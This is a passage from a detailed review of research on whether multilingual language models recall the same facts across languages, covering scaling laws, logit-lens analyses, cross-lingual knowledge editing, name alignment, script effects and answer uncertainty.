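Covering four times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. If a model with 1 billion parameters learns 10 languages from 100 billion tokens, a model for 40 languages would need 1.4 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens. Each language would have 6.85 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. This assumes the text is split equally among languages, which is unusual in practice.

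Transfer also depends on the pair of languages. Longpre and colleagues scored language pairs on a scale where zero means the second language neither helps nor hurts. Languages that shared a script interfered with each other less on average, scoring −0.23 compared with −0.39 for those with different scripts.

However, ATLAS predicts loss on text, not agreement on facts. Loss is an average over all tokens, and the founding date of a sports organisation accounts for very few of them. The English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters predicted text slightly better than a model trained on only one of its languages, yet it shared almost no facts between the two languages. A developer who follows ATLAS could add languages without losing fluency and still get a model that states a fact in only one of them.

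### Do models know a country best in its own language?

If local text matters, models should do best on facts about a country in that country's language. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 800 questions in 13 languages. Each question asks which country a city, artist, politician or landmark belongs to. Several models correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English or Swahili.

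All 14 open models made fewer errors when the answer was the country associated with the question's language. These are the results for two developers' models:

| Model | Errors in the country's own language (%) | Errors in other languages (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.7 | 66.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.1 | 47.5 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.6 | 25.8 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
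| Gemma 2 2B | 10.0 | 45.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.0 | 22.3 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.2 | 16.5 | 12.2 |

The home advantage shrinks considerably with size, but it may not measure knowledge. A model that had learned none of the facts and always named the country of the question's language would make no errors in the first column and only errors in the second. Small models may sometimes answer this way, as mBERT did. A larger model that has learned more answers would guess less often, so its home advantage would shrink even if its languages shared no more facts than before.

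The home advantage also depends little on how much text a language has. Across all the models, it was 26 points for English, Chinese, French and Japanese, and 24 points for a group of languages with little text, including Nepali and Swahili, even though errors were much more common in the second group.

The results differ for questions that can't be answered by naming the local country. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for 100 official statistics about Nigeria, mostly on population and health, and for the equivalent British and American figures. It asked every question in English and in four languages spoken in Nigeria.

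On average, the models correctly answered 20% of the questions about Nigeria in English but only 11% in Yorùbá, the lowest accuracy for any combination of language and country. For Britain and the United States, accuracy was about 50% in English and 27% in Yorùbá. Asking in Yorùbá therefore gave no advantage even on questions about Nigeria. One likely reason is that Nigeria publishes its official statistics mainly in English, which would make English the source language even for facts about Nigeria.

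No model exceeded 31% on the Nigerian questions in any language. GPT-5.6 scored 28% in English and 31% in Igbo, so its accuracy was fairly even across the two, but mainly because it was low in both. Letting models answer in English hardly helped, which suggests that they lacked the facts rather than the words to express them. However, 81 of the Nigerian answers come from a single survey report, so the test measures whether models had learned that report more than it measures their general knowledge of Nigeria.

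### Mentions of a name barely matter

A model doesn't seem to need Korean text about a subject to answer a question about it in Korean. For each subject in ECLeKTic, Piratla and colleagues counted in how many of six languages web text mentions it, and in how many of them models answer correctly. The first number barely predicted the second. Models could answer the question about Pavagadh in almost every language, even though they had probably never seen the name written in most of them.

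This does not necessarily contradict the strong effect of frequency in OLMo, because the two studies counted different things. Liu and colleagues counted documents that contain both the subject and the answer. A Korean travel page can mention the pilgrimage site Pavagadh without containing the answer to ECLeKTic's question about it. OLMo's correct answers in Arabic were also only weakly related to how often the facts appeared in Arabic text.

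The amount of text in the target language also made little difference on ECLeKTic. For facts from English or Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall success was 39.9% when the target was the other of those two languages and 38.7% when it was Hebrew or Indonesian, which have less text. For facts from Hebrew or Indonesian, the figures were 28.7% and 29.1%. The source language mattered more, probably because the model had learned fewer of the Hebrew and Indonesian facts. With only two languages in each group, this evidence is only suggestive.

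Recognising names seems to be a bigger obstacle. When Piratla and colleagues replaced the names in a question with their source-language spellings, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70% of the accuracy they had lost. More Korean text won't necessarily teach a model that a Korean spelling and a Hindi one refer to the same place.

### Which imbalances should scale reduce?

Scale should help most with facts that already appear in many languages but too rarely in some of them for a model to learn. If a developer trains on ten times as much text with the same mix of languages, a fact that appeared in 20 Hebrew documents will appear in about 200. Recall in English has less room to improve, because models already recall most such facts in English. But a fact that was missing from the original Hebrew text may still be missing from the larger set.

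Competition between languages for parameters should also matter less in large models. By the ATLAS formula, going from 10 languages to 160 requires only about twice the parameters and 7.5 times the text. Current flagship models probably have enough parameters that this competition isn't their main problem, at least for loss.

Adding more text in the same mix does not remove differences in subject matter between languages. Ten times as much Greek text will still mention Athens more often than Madrid, so a model will still predict better if it uses the language of a question as a clue. A larger model may share more facts across languages despite this, as the rise from 0.9% to 5.9% in the English–Arabic experiment suggests, but training still rewards keeping them separate. Adding text that covers the same facts in both languages weakens that reward.

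Scale alone also won't supply facts that don't appear in the training text in any language. If a developer doubled a model's training text without including the Nigerian survey report, the model would still not know most of the report's figures in English or Yorùbá.

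## Is a fact stored once, or once for each language?

When a model gives the right year for Kreeda Bharti in both Hindi and Hebrew, it may have stored the fact once or separately for each language. The difference matters for scale because a model that stores each fact once can use text in any language to improve its answers in all of them, while a model that stores separate copies has to learn each one from text in that language.

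Researchers test whether a model stores a fact once or once for each language by looking at the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, or by changing the fact in one language and checking whether it changes in the others.

### Three steps from question to answer

Most of this research starts from the same account of how a multilingual model recalls a fact. The model first converts the question into a form that depends little on the language it was asked in. It then retrieves the answer in that form and converts it into the language of the question. Given a Chinese question about Canada's capital, the model would form general representations of "capital" and "Canada", retrieve something close to the English word "Ottawa", and then produce the city's Chinese name.

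A model predicts the next token in a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers from the previous one, and a final calculation turns the last layer's numbers into a probability for every token that could come next. A research tool called the logit lens applies that final calculation to the numbers from an intermediate layer, showing which token would be most probable if the model stopped there.

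Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, used the lens on BLOOM-560m and Llama 2 7B. (They also created KLAR, the set of facts that Liu and colleagues later used.) In Llama 2, which has 32 layers, the right answer began to rise in the rankings around layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. From layer 28, the English answer fell while the answer in the question's language kept rising.

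They also compared the model's activations for pairs of questions in different languages. Some pairs asked the same question, some asked for the capitals of two different countries, and some asked for unrelated facts, such as Canada's capital and Spain's official language. The unrelated pairs diverged around layer 9, so by then the activations reflected what kind of fact each question asked for. The pairs about different capitals diverged from layer 12, when the model was presumably retrieving the answer. The pairs that asked the same question stayed similar until layer 28. These results fit the three steps well.

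The shared form doesn't have to be English. For Chinese questions, the lens showed mostly English tokens in the later middle layers of Llama 2, but a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages in BLOOM. English made up about 90% of Llama 2's training text and 31% of BLOOM's. The lens can also mislead, because it displays every representation as the nearest token, even one that belongs to no language.

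### Where recall breaks down

Wang and colleagues concluded that models fail mainly at the last step. When they asked Llama 2 for Canada's capital in Chinese, "Ottawa" appeared in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese name for Toronto. Across the errors they examined, the right answer was typically a strong candidate in the middle layers, but a wrong one overtook it near the end. Replacing the last layers with a simpler calculation raised accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% for Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM. This suggests the last layers cause some errors, but replacing them removed only about one error in six.

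Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found that most failures happen before the model reaches the right answer in English. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model answered about 21% of the questions correctly. For another 17%, the right answer appeared in English around layer 21, but the final answer was wrong. For the remaining 62%, the right English answer never ranked first.

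The two studies differ partly because they looked at different errors. Wang and colleagues focused on questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, so the model had evidently learned the fact. Lu and colleagues counted all errors, including those on questions the model might also have failed in English. The lens can't show whether, in those 62 cases, the model misread a name, failed to find the fact or had never learned it.

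Some of those failures do seem to depend on the language of the question. Before the answer appears, the lens often shows a word for the kind of fact requested, such as "religion" when the question is about Thailand's main religion. At layer 16, this happened for 43% of English questions and 33% of questions in the other languages. The model was therefore less likely to identify the kind of fact requested when the question wasn't in English.

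Missing vocabulary does not fully explain the conversion failures. The model got 56% of the answers right when Lu and colleagues asked it to translate them, compared with 21% when it had to recall them. When its internal activations were shifted towards the pattern they take during translation, the model correctly converted 68% of its right English answers, up from 40%.

That 40% is hard to reconcile with a strict three-step process. If every correct final answer had first appeared in English, the model would have converted about 21 of 38 right English answers, or 55%. Part of the difference may be because Lu and colleagues measured the 40% on only some of the questions. Any remaining difference must come from correct answers that the model reached without a right English answer appearing first.

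In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan help to separate the first step from the last. They kept each sentence in English but wrote the subject's name in another language, for example "Paris" in Tamil in "Paris is the capital of ___". The model has to recognise the foreign name but can answer in English, so it doesn't have to convert the answer into another language at the end.

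In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, predictions for the mixed and all-English sentences grew less alike from layer to layer if the name was in a language dissimilar to English, such as Arabic or Tamil. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they grew more alike from the middle layers onward but diverged again in the last layer. The researchers call this a bottleneck. The answer could stay in English, so translating it can't fully explain failures in the final layers. The foreign name may, for instance, make the model more likely to predict words in its language next.

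### Changing a fact in one language

The logit lens shows an answer forming, but not whether two languages use the same stored fact. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*. They took a fact that a model got right, such as Alan Turing's birthplace, and adjusted the model's parameters until it gave a particular false answer in one language. They then asked about the same fact in 12 other languages. The false answer should appear in all of them if the model stores the fact once, and in none of them if it stores a separate copy for each language.

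Their measure of sharing from language A to language B is:

Sharing = facts with the new false answer in both A and B ÷ facts with the new false answer in A

*Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that such edits carry over poorly between languages. Ifergan and colleagues used this carry-over as a measure, editing 500 facts per language in several models with 7 billion parameters. The table compares how often edits carried over with how often a model that knew a fact in one language also knew it in the other. The last two rows are for a version of Mistral 7B with extra training in Hebrew and English.

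| Model | Languages | Known in second language if known in first (%) | Edit carried over (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Pairs with the same script | 54.7 | 37.6 |
| BLOOM 7B | Pairs with different scripts | 36.0 | 8.4 |
| Hebrew Mistral 7B | Hebrew to English | 13 | 10 |
| Hebrew Mistral 7B | English to Hebrew | 18 | 6 |

When BLOOM could recall a fact in one language, it could also recall it in a language with a different script 36% of the time, but an edit to a fact in one language carried over to the other only 8.4% of the time. If the edits worked perfectly, less than a quarter of the overlap would come from shared storage, and the model must have learned the other facts separately in each language.

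A high consistency score is weak evidence that two languages share stored facts, because languages whose answers agree more can share fewer facts. Models' correct answers in Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, which use the Cyrillic script, overlapped more with those in Latin-script languages than with one another. Yet edits to facts spread better among the three Cyrillic languages than between Cyrillic and Latin ones.

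Spelling may exaggerate the effect of script, however. Suppose an edit makes the model place Turing's birth in Leipzig. The French answer is also "Leipzig", so an edit that merely makes those tokens more likely after Turing's name will seem to carry over to French. In Russian, the model would have to produce "Лейпциг", which has no letters in common with the English spelling. Edits could therefore fail to reach Russian even if the model used the same stored fact for both languages.

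The editing methods are also imprecise. After an edit, the models still answered over 70% of unrelated questions correctly, but a precise edit would have preserved nearly all of those answers. But three editing methods gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.87, so the pattern doesn't depend on one technique.

Ifergan and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy models lose by not sharing facts across languages. On average, the models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one of the 13 languages, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one. Full sharing could therefore raise accuracy in the best language by about half. (The paper's abstract puts the increase at up to 150%, which looks like the ratio of the first two figures rather than the increase.) Even half is probably too high. A fact counted as known in a language if the model got any of three wordings right, so a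 model had up to 39 chances to guess it across all 13 languages, compared with three in its best language.

### Recognising the same name

A model can't use a shared fact unless it can identify who or what the question is about. Entity alignment is its ability to match the names of a person, place or thing across two languages. Liu and colleagues measured it by having their 12 models translate the names in KLAR's facts, such as France and Paris, between every pair of the 17 languages. The better a model translated the subjects' names between two languages, the more its correct answers in those languages overlapped, with a correlation above 0.7 in every model. But a model that is good at two languages should do well at both tasks, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

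Liu and colleagues examined individual facts, counting a fact as aligned between two languages if the model could translate its subject or its answer in at least one direction. Models recalled fewer than 10% of the non-aligned facts correctly in both languages, so some ability to match names across languages seems nearly essential for recalling a fact in both.

Being able to translate the names in a fact is far from sufficient for getting the fact right in both languages. Gemma 3 12B could translate at least one of the names for over 99% of the facts, but was right in both languages for only 64%. Being unable to translate any of the names can therefore explain at most about 1% of its remaining failures. In OLMo 2 1B, which is mainly English, it could explain up to 46%.

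Liu and colleagues then added the subject's English name in brackets after its name in the question. This raised the Jaccard index, the overlap of correct answers, in every model:

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.83 |
| Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B) | 0.54 → 0.63 | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.74 → 0.82 |
| Qwen 3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
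| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 0.27 → 0.28 | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.39 → 0.55 |

The relative gains shrink as models get larger in the three multilingual families, from 17% to 6% in Gemma, for example. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models already match names better, but larger models also have less room to improve. In Llama, the English name closed 20% of the gap to a perfect index of 1 in the smallest model, 28% in the middle one and 31% in the largest. Names seem to cause at least as large a share of the remaining failures in larger models as in smaller ones.

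OLMo 2 shows the opposite trend even in relative terms, presumably because its larger models had stored many more facts from English text that they couldn't recall when asked in other languages.

An English name helps a model even when it can already translate that name. Models evidently don't always use a skill they have when answering a factual question. Llama 3.2 3B showed a similar pattern in experiments by Lu and colleagues, where it could often translate an answer on request but failed to do so during recall.

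### How much depends on script?

Names are harder to match when the two languages use different scripts. Bandarkar and colleagues got their estimate that different scripts cost a model 12 to 13 points by fitting an equation to five reasoning models' answers on ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo. For ECLeKTic, its main terms were:

Chance of a correct answer = baseline for the model and source language + 1.00 × reading score + 0.12 × same script

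The reading score is the model's accuracy, from 0 to 1, on a reading comprehension test in the language of the question. The test includes the text needed to answer, so it measures command of the language rather than stored facts. "Same script" is 1 if the source language and the language of the question share a script, and 0 otherwise.

Belonging to the same language family made no significant difference once the equation included script. Nor did it make a significant difference whether the question was in the source language or another language in the same script. If a model read Italian and Spanish equally well, a question about a fact from Spanish text would thus be about as easy in Italian as in Spanish. Goldman and colleagues found a similar pattern with Indonesian, which is unrelated to the European languages in their test but uses the Latin script. Facts moved between Indonesian and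 those languages about as easily as among the European languages themselves.

The benchmarks themselves may account for some of the 12 points. An obscure monastery or local politician may have no agreed spelling in another script, which makes the translated question harder for anybody. Bandarkar and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, which compared answers to identical questions. They started each model's reasoning with a sentence that gave the key name in its original spelling. As a control, they used the same sentence without the name. These are the percentages of ECLeKTic questions answered correctly:

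| Model | Different scripts, control → with name | Same script, control → with name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.3 → 20.7 | 24.8 → 25.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 26.1 → 28.6 | 32.7 → 32.7 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 22.6 → 24.7 | 30.1 → 31.2 |

The original name helped mainly when the scripts differed, by about 2 points on average, compared with 0.5 when they were the same. But it closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two groups of questions, much less than the 60 to 70% that Piratla and colleagues recovered with Gemini 2.0 models. Perhaps this is because the three models tested here all reason before answering and may already work out some of the original names.

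Bandarkar and colleagues also trained two models to consider what the original name might be. One training example is a Hungarian question about "Dzeelda", which the reasoning identifies as a misspelling of the video game series Zelda. They spot-checked the examples and found valid answers, but didn't require every answer to be right because they wanted to teach the habit, not the facts. After training on 387 examples, Qwen 3 30B's accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1% to 18.9%. GPT-OSS 120B, trained on 599 examples, also improved slightly. The gains were larger on questions that crossed scripts, as one would expect if the habit helped, but Qwen's overall gain of 0.8 points could be partly chance.

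A shared script isn't essential for agreement either. Ai, Ihsani and Kan compared two similar fill-in-the-blank models, XLM-R, with a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, and XLM-V, with about 900,000. A larger vocabulary can include more whole words, so languages share fewer word fragments. XLM-V was slightly more consistent in every group of languages, though it should have been less consistent if agreement depended on shared fragments.

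### What hints can recover

Supplying a name helps only with the first step of recall. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help with ECLeKTic's questions, up to the passage that contained the answer. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the model's accuracy when asked in the source language with the same help.

| Help given | Overall success (%) | Transfer score (%) | Right in source language (%) |
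|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 62.3 | 55 |
| General hint to use other languages | 35.3 | 64.4 | 55 |
| Name of the source language | 41.4 | 70.0 | 59 |
| Source language and original article title | 47.4 | 75.8 | 63 |
| Passage in the source language | 94.3 | 96.0 | 98 |

The jump to 94.3% doesn't prove that the model had the facts but couldn't access them from other languages. Without the passage, the model answered only 55% of the questions correctly in their source language, so perfect transfer would have raised overall success to 55% at most. Most of the 60-point gain came from the passage supplying facts that the model could not recall in any language.

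When the answer was in the passage, Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely had trouble putting it into the language of the question. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost most of its correct English answers at that step. The contrast suggests that stronger models fail mainly at finding the fact, although converting an answer from memory may be harder than converting one from a text.

Adding the article title, which gives the subject's name in its original spelling, raised overall success by 6 points over naming the language alone. Even with the title, the model failed to carry over about a quarter of the facts it got right in the source language. It may have recalled some of these only weakly, so that its correct answer in the source language was partly luck.

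### Do larger models share more?

Some of the most direct evidence that larger models share more features between languages comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025). Features are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts. When Anthropic's researchers asked its Claude model for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each. These activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

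This compares two models, which may also differ in their training, and it looks at common concepts. Every language has plenty of text containing words for "small" and "large", so a model has many chances to connect them. Hebrew text gives it almost no chance to do the same for the name Kreeda Bharti. A model could share all its everyday concepts across languages and still be unable to connect the Hebrew spelling of that name with the Hindi one.

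Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, seem to have found the opposite trend. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion on multiple-choice questions. At various layers, they used the logit lens to compare the answer options in the language of the question with the same options in English:

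Language ratio = log (probability of the options in the question's language ÷ probability of the options in English)

A ratio below zero means that the model's internal numbers are closer to English than to the language of the question. In the smaller models, the ratio fell below zero in the middle layers, as expected under the three-step account. The larger models were closer to the language of the question, and in Gemma 2 27B the ratio was above zero from layer 22 onward. The larger models were also more accurate, but according to Lim and colleagues, their consistency improved little given their size.

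Within a model, languages with a higher ratio tended to benefit less from what the model got right in other languages. It is unclear whether size weakens this link. On a reading test in 122 languages, the correlation went from −0.5 in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to zero in the largest, but on a test of everyday reasoning it was about −0.9 in both. The ratio may also partly reflect how a model splits words. If it breaks a language's words into many fragments, the later fragments are easy to predict from the earlier ones, which raises the average probability of the options. Models tend to split words this way in languages with little training text, where they do worse anyway.

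The results from Anthropic and from Lim and colleagues don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic counted features that several languages share, whether or not they resemble English, while the language ratio measures only resemblance to English. A large model could represent largeness the same way for French and Chinese questions but start preparing the French or Chinese word earlier. Its languages would then share more features, even though its representations would resemble English less.

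More sharing hasn't reliably brought more agreement. Ai, Ihsani and Kan found that the largest XLM-R model, with 10 billion parameters, represented sentences with English and foreign names more similarly than a smaller version did, but its consistency didn't improve correspondingly. They suggest that similar representations may be necessary for agreement but aren't sufficient. This makes sense if the final layers can still undo the similarity, as they did in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

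Agreement can also rise without more sharing, because a larger model has room to store more separate copies of the same fact. A model can't learn separate copies from text in each language if the fact appears only in Hindi text, so agreement on such facts is a better sign of sharing. On ECLeKTic, which tests such facts, the transfer score rose only slowly with size among the larger Qwen 2.5 models.

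## Is a wrong answer in another language a different claim or a less certain one?

When Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a wrong founding year for Kreeda Bharti in Hebrew, its most likely answer in Hebrew may be a different year from its most likely answer in Hindi. Or the most likely year may be the same in both languages but less probable in Hebrew, so that other years often come up. A single answer can't distinguish the two cases. The difference matters for scale because larger models tend to be more certain about the facts they have learned. Greater certainty will make a model's answers agree more often if its most likely year is the same in both languages, but disagree more consistently if the years differ.

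### The case for a barrier

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* that a model that learned a fact in one language struggles to use it in another, even if it translates well between the two. They call this a "knowledge barrier". Fully translated questions can't show it, because the model may have learned the fact in both languages. So they mixed languages within questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. In the main version, the question and each of the four options appeared in a language picked at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% in English to 68.6% on the mixed questions, and the other 14 models' accuracy also fell.

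Models were least accurate when only the correct option was in another language, and more accurate than on all-English questions when only a wrong option was. They evidently avoid the option that isn't in English. This error is systematic, but it looks more like a bias in choosing options than a failure to reach stored facts, since that failure alone would not raise accuracy when a wrong option is translated.

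Showing models solved examples to get them used to the format doesn't remove the problem. Five mixed-language examples raised Llama 3 8B's mixed-language accuracy from 48.6% to 51.7%, but English examples raised its English accuracy from 60.5% to 65.0%, so the gap grew slightly. GPT-4 reached 77.7% with five mixed-language examples, close to its English score, but that comparison is less fair because the English score was measured without examples.

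Chua and colleagues also trained models on English text about Harry Potter and about 200 invented authors. The models learned from this text but still did best when asked in English. The result for the invented authors is weaker evidence because the score counted words shared with the English answer, so a correct reply in French would have scored lower. However, the models mostly replied in English.

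### The same answer with less certainty

Piratla and colleagues think most errors in the target language are of the less certain kind. Their model starts with a score z for each possible answer and a scale α that determines how strongly the scores affect the probabilities:

Probability of answer k in the source language = e^(α_source × z_k) ÷ sum of e^(α_source × z_i) over all answers

An unbiased error leaves the scores z as they are but lowers the scale. The same answer stays on top, with a flatter distribution around it:

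Probability of answer k in the target language = e^(α_target × z_k) ÷ sum of e^(α_target × z_i) over all answers

A biased error replaces the scores with a different set that ranks another answer first. "Biased" means that the answer differs from the source-language answer, which may itself be wrong.

In this invented example, the target scale is half the source scale, so the target probabilities are the square roots of the source probabilities, rescaled to add up to 100%. The biased column swaps the first two years.

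| Year | Source language | Target language, unbiased | Target language, biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 64% | 44% | 22% |
| 1986 | 16% | 22% | 44% |
| 1995 | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| 2001 | 4% | 11% | 11% |

If someone asks a question once in each language, the two answers match 36% of the time in the unbiased case and 25% in the biased one, so the two cases are hard to tell apart on a single question. Asking it many times in each language should separate the two kinds of error, because the most frequent answers in each language will almost always match in the unbiased case and almost never in the biased one.

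At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable next token. Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave 1986 for Kreeda Bharti every time, whereas its answers at the default temperature averaged 1991.7, close to the correct 1992. Piratla and colleagues conclude that a temperature of zero introduces a bias of its own. That is plausible for a model that reasons before it answers, because the most probable line of reasoning need not lead to the most frequent answer. Averages of years can also mislead. A model that said 1982 half the time and 2002 the other half would average 1992 without ever giving that year.

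The objection to zero temperature doesn't apply to most of the barrier evidence. In the mixed-language test, Chua and colleagues took the option to which the model gave the highest probability or, for GPT-4 and similar models, the first token at a temperature of zero. Flattening a distribution doesn't change which option is most probable, so the errors that mixing languages added were biased by Piratla and colleagues' definition, at least for those models and that wording.

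### Ten answers to each question

Piratla and colleagues asked five models every question ten times in each language. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The questions came from ECLeKTic and from about 2,000 of the mixed-language MMLU questions.

ECLeKTic's answers are free text, so the researchers compared them using an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. For each question, they averaged the lists for the ten source-language answers, averaged the lists for the answers in the other 11 languages, and measured the distance between the two averages. Their baseline for agreement was the typical distance between correct answers, which isn't zero because wording varies by language. With ten answers, the distance was within the margin of error of that baseline for about 90%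 of the questions. The corresponding estimate for mixed-language MMLU was 95%.

The distance also shrank steadily as the number of answers rose from one to ten. This alone is weak evidence that the two languages agree, because averaging removes random scatter even if they favour different answers. The remaining distance matters more, but several features of the test could make it look too small.

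The target average pools 11 languages. If a model favours a different country in each language, much as mBERT did, these biases may partly cancel in the average. Embeddings reflect the language of a text as well as its meaning. When the researchers plotted answers, they had to skip the two strongest dimensions because these mainly reflected script. If script contributes much of the benchmark distance, two universities in Argentina may look like the same answer.

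The 95% for MMLU depends on a lenient count of mismatches. When the two languages favour different options, the question adds only the difference in the probability of the source-language favourite. Suppose a model picks option A in six of ten attempts in English, but in the mixed version picks A four times and B five times. The favourite has changed, but the question adds only 0.2 to the count. If 0.2 were typical of such questions, a 5% mismatch would mean that the favourite changed on a quarter of all questions.

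More importantly, both percentages are shares of all questions, including those a model gets right in every language, rather than shares of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cross-lingual gap on ECLeKTic was 11 points. If it answered the 10% of questions outside the benchmark correctly only in the source language, they would account for almost all of that gap. This is an extreme case, and some of those questions have translation errors, but the 90% figure can't rule it out.

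Questions with a year as the answer avoid the problems with embeddings. In three of four models, ten attempts per question raised accuracy in the target languages until it no longer differed significantly from accuracy in the source language. This is the most direct support for the claim that scatter causes the gap. However, ECLeKTic has only about 70 such questions, so source accuracy alone has a standard error of about 6 points, and the comparison could easily miss a gap of 10 points.

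### What greater certainty guarantees

If errors are unbiased, certainty in the source language sets a minimum for certainty in the target language. Let c be the probability of the most likely answer in the source language, m the number of possible answers and γ the target scale divided by the source scale. Piratla and colleagues prove that:

Probability of the same answer in the target language ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + (m − 1)^(1 − γ) × ((1 − c) ÷ c)^γ)

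With ten possible answers and a relative scale of 0.5, the first factor is the square root of 9, or 3. If c is 0.9, the second factor is the square root of 1/9, or 1/3. Their product is 1, so the guaranteed probability is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The table gives other values, including some for 100 possible answers.

| Probability in source language | Guaranteed in target language, 10 answers | Guaranteed in target language, 100 answers |
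|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 23% |
| 99% | 77% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 76% |

These are worst cases, in which all the other answers are equally likely. The guarantee is weak for questions with many possible answers, such as questions about a person's name, unless the model is almost certain in the source language.

This account predicts that scale should bring agreement even if it doesn't specifically improve transfer. A larger model that has learned a fact more firmly in Hindi should also state it more reliably in Hebrew. But the gap between the languages may not shrink right away. In the worst case with ten answers, it grows from 25 to 40 points as source-language certainty rises from 50% to 90%, then falls to 22 points at 99% and 9 points at 99.9%. The gap could therefore widen across several model sizes even if the account is correct.

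Bajpai and colleagues found that on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multiple-choice test in 29 languages, the gap between English and the other languages grew from 2.7 points for Gemma 3 1B to 6.4 points for the 27B model. Yet the HAT score, which adjusts for how reliably a model answers in the source language, rose from 58% to 77%. Across their 20 models, a straight-line fit to accuracy in the source language explained over 94% of the variation in accuracy in the other languages on each of three tests.

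GPT-OSS fits the prediction particularly well. The two versions had almost the same HAT score on ECLeKTic, and the larger one did better in the target languages mainly because it reliably answered more questions in their source language.

The same data also seem to conflict with the theory. Taken literally, the GPT-OSS models' HAT scores of about 80% mean that even when the models always get a fact right in the source language, they get it wrong in a fifth of attempts in other languages. Such failures should be rare if errors are purely unbiased. The conflict may not be real, because the researchers fitted a straight line through zero, and a model that is right in ten of ten attempts could still have a true success rate of 95%. A better test would take facts that a model gets right in hundreds of attempts in the source language and check whether the failures in other languages disappear.

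Piratla and colleagues found that languages agreed more often on questions where the model's source-language answers varied less. Where those answers varied least, the gap between languages almost vanished. But at least on the MMLU questions, the most consistent answers may be about facts the model learned separately in several languages.

### Asking in several languages at once

Another way to reduce scatter is to ask a question in several languages within one prompt. Piratla and colleagues added up to five translations to each question and had the model answer once. They left out translations in the source language's script, so that the prompt never revealed the original spelling of a name. With five translations, overall success on ECLeKTic rose in all five models:

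| Model | Gain in overall success (points) | Cross-lingual gap, question alone → with five translations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 | 10.9 → 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 8.8 → 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5 | 3.8 → −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.9 | 6.0 → 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.0 | 13.4 → 8.5 |

Each gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, but all five moved in the same direction. On MultiLoKo's English questions, five translations raised overall success by 1 to 6 points. Having the model first translate the question into English was less dependable on ECLeKTic. It helped DeepSeek-R1 as much as the five translations did, but slightly lowered the scores of both GPT-5 models.

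We would expect these gains if translations average out noise, but translations also add information. A Hebrew spelling of an Indian name may be ambiguous, and an English or Korean version next to it narrows down what it could refer to. Even a model with a real barrier between Hebrew and Hindi could benefit from that. The method is also hard to use in practice because it relied on human-checked translations from ECLeKTic itself.

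In the hardest case, where models had to state facts from Hebrew text in Indonesian or the reverse, five translations lowered overall success for four of the five models. GPT-5 fell from 46.6% to 31.0% and GPT-5 mini from 26.8% to 14.6%. These scores seem to be based on only about 80 questions, so chance may explain part of the drop. Still, they don't support Piratla and colleagues' statement that the findings hold for every combination of languages with more and less text. The researchers do say that their analysis may apply only to languages that are well represented in the training text. None of ECLeKTic's 12 languages has as little text as Yorùbá, for example.

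### Can a barrier look like uncertainty?

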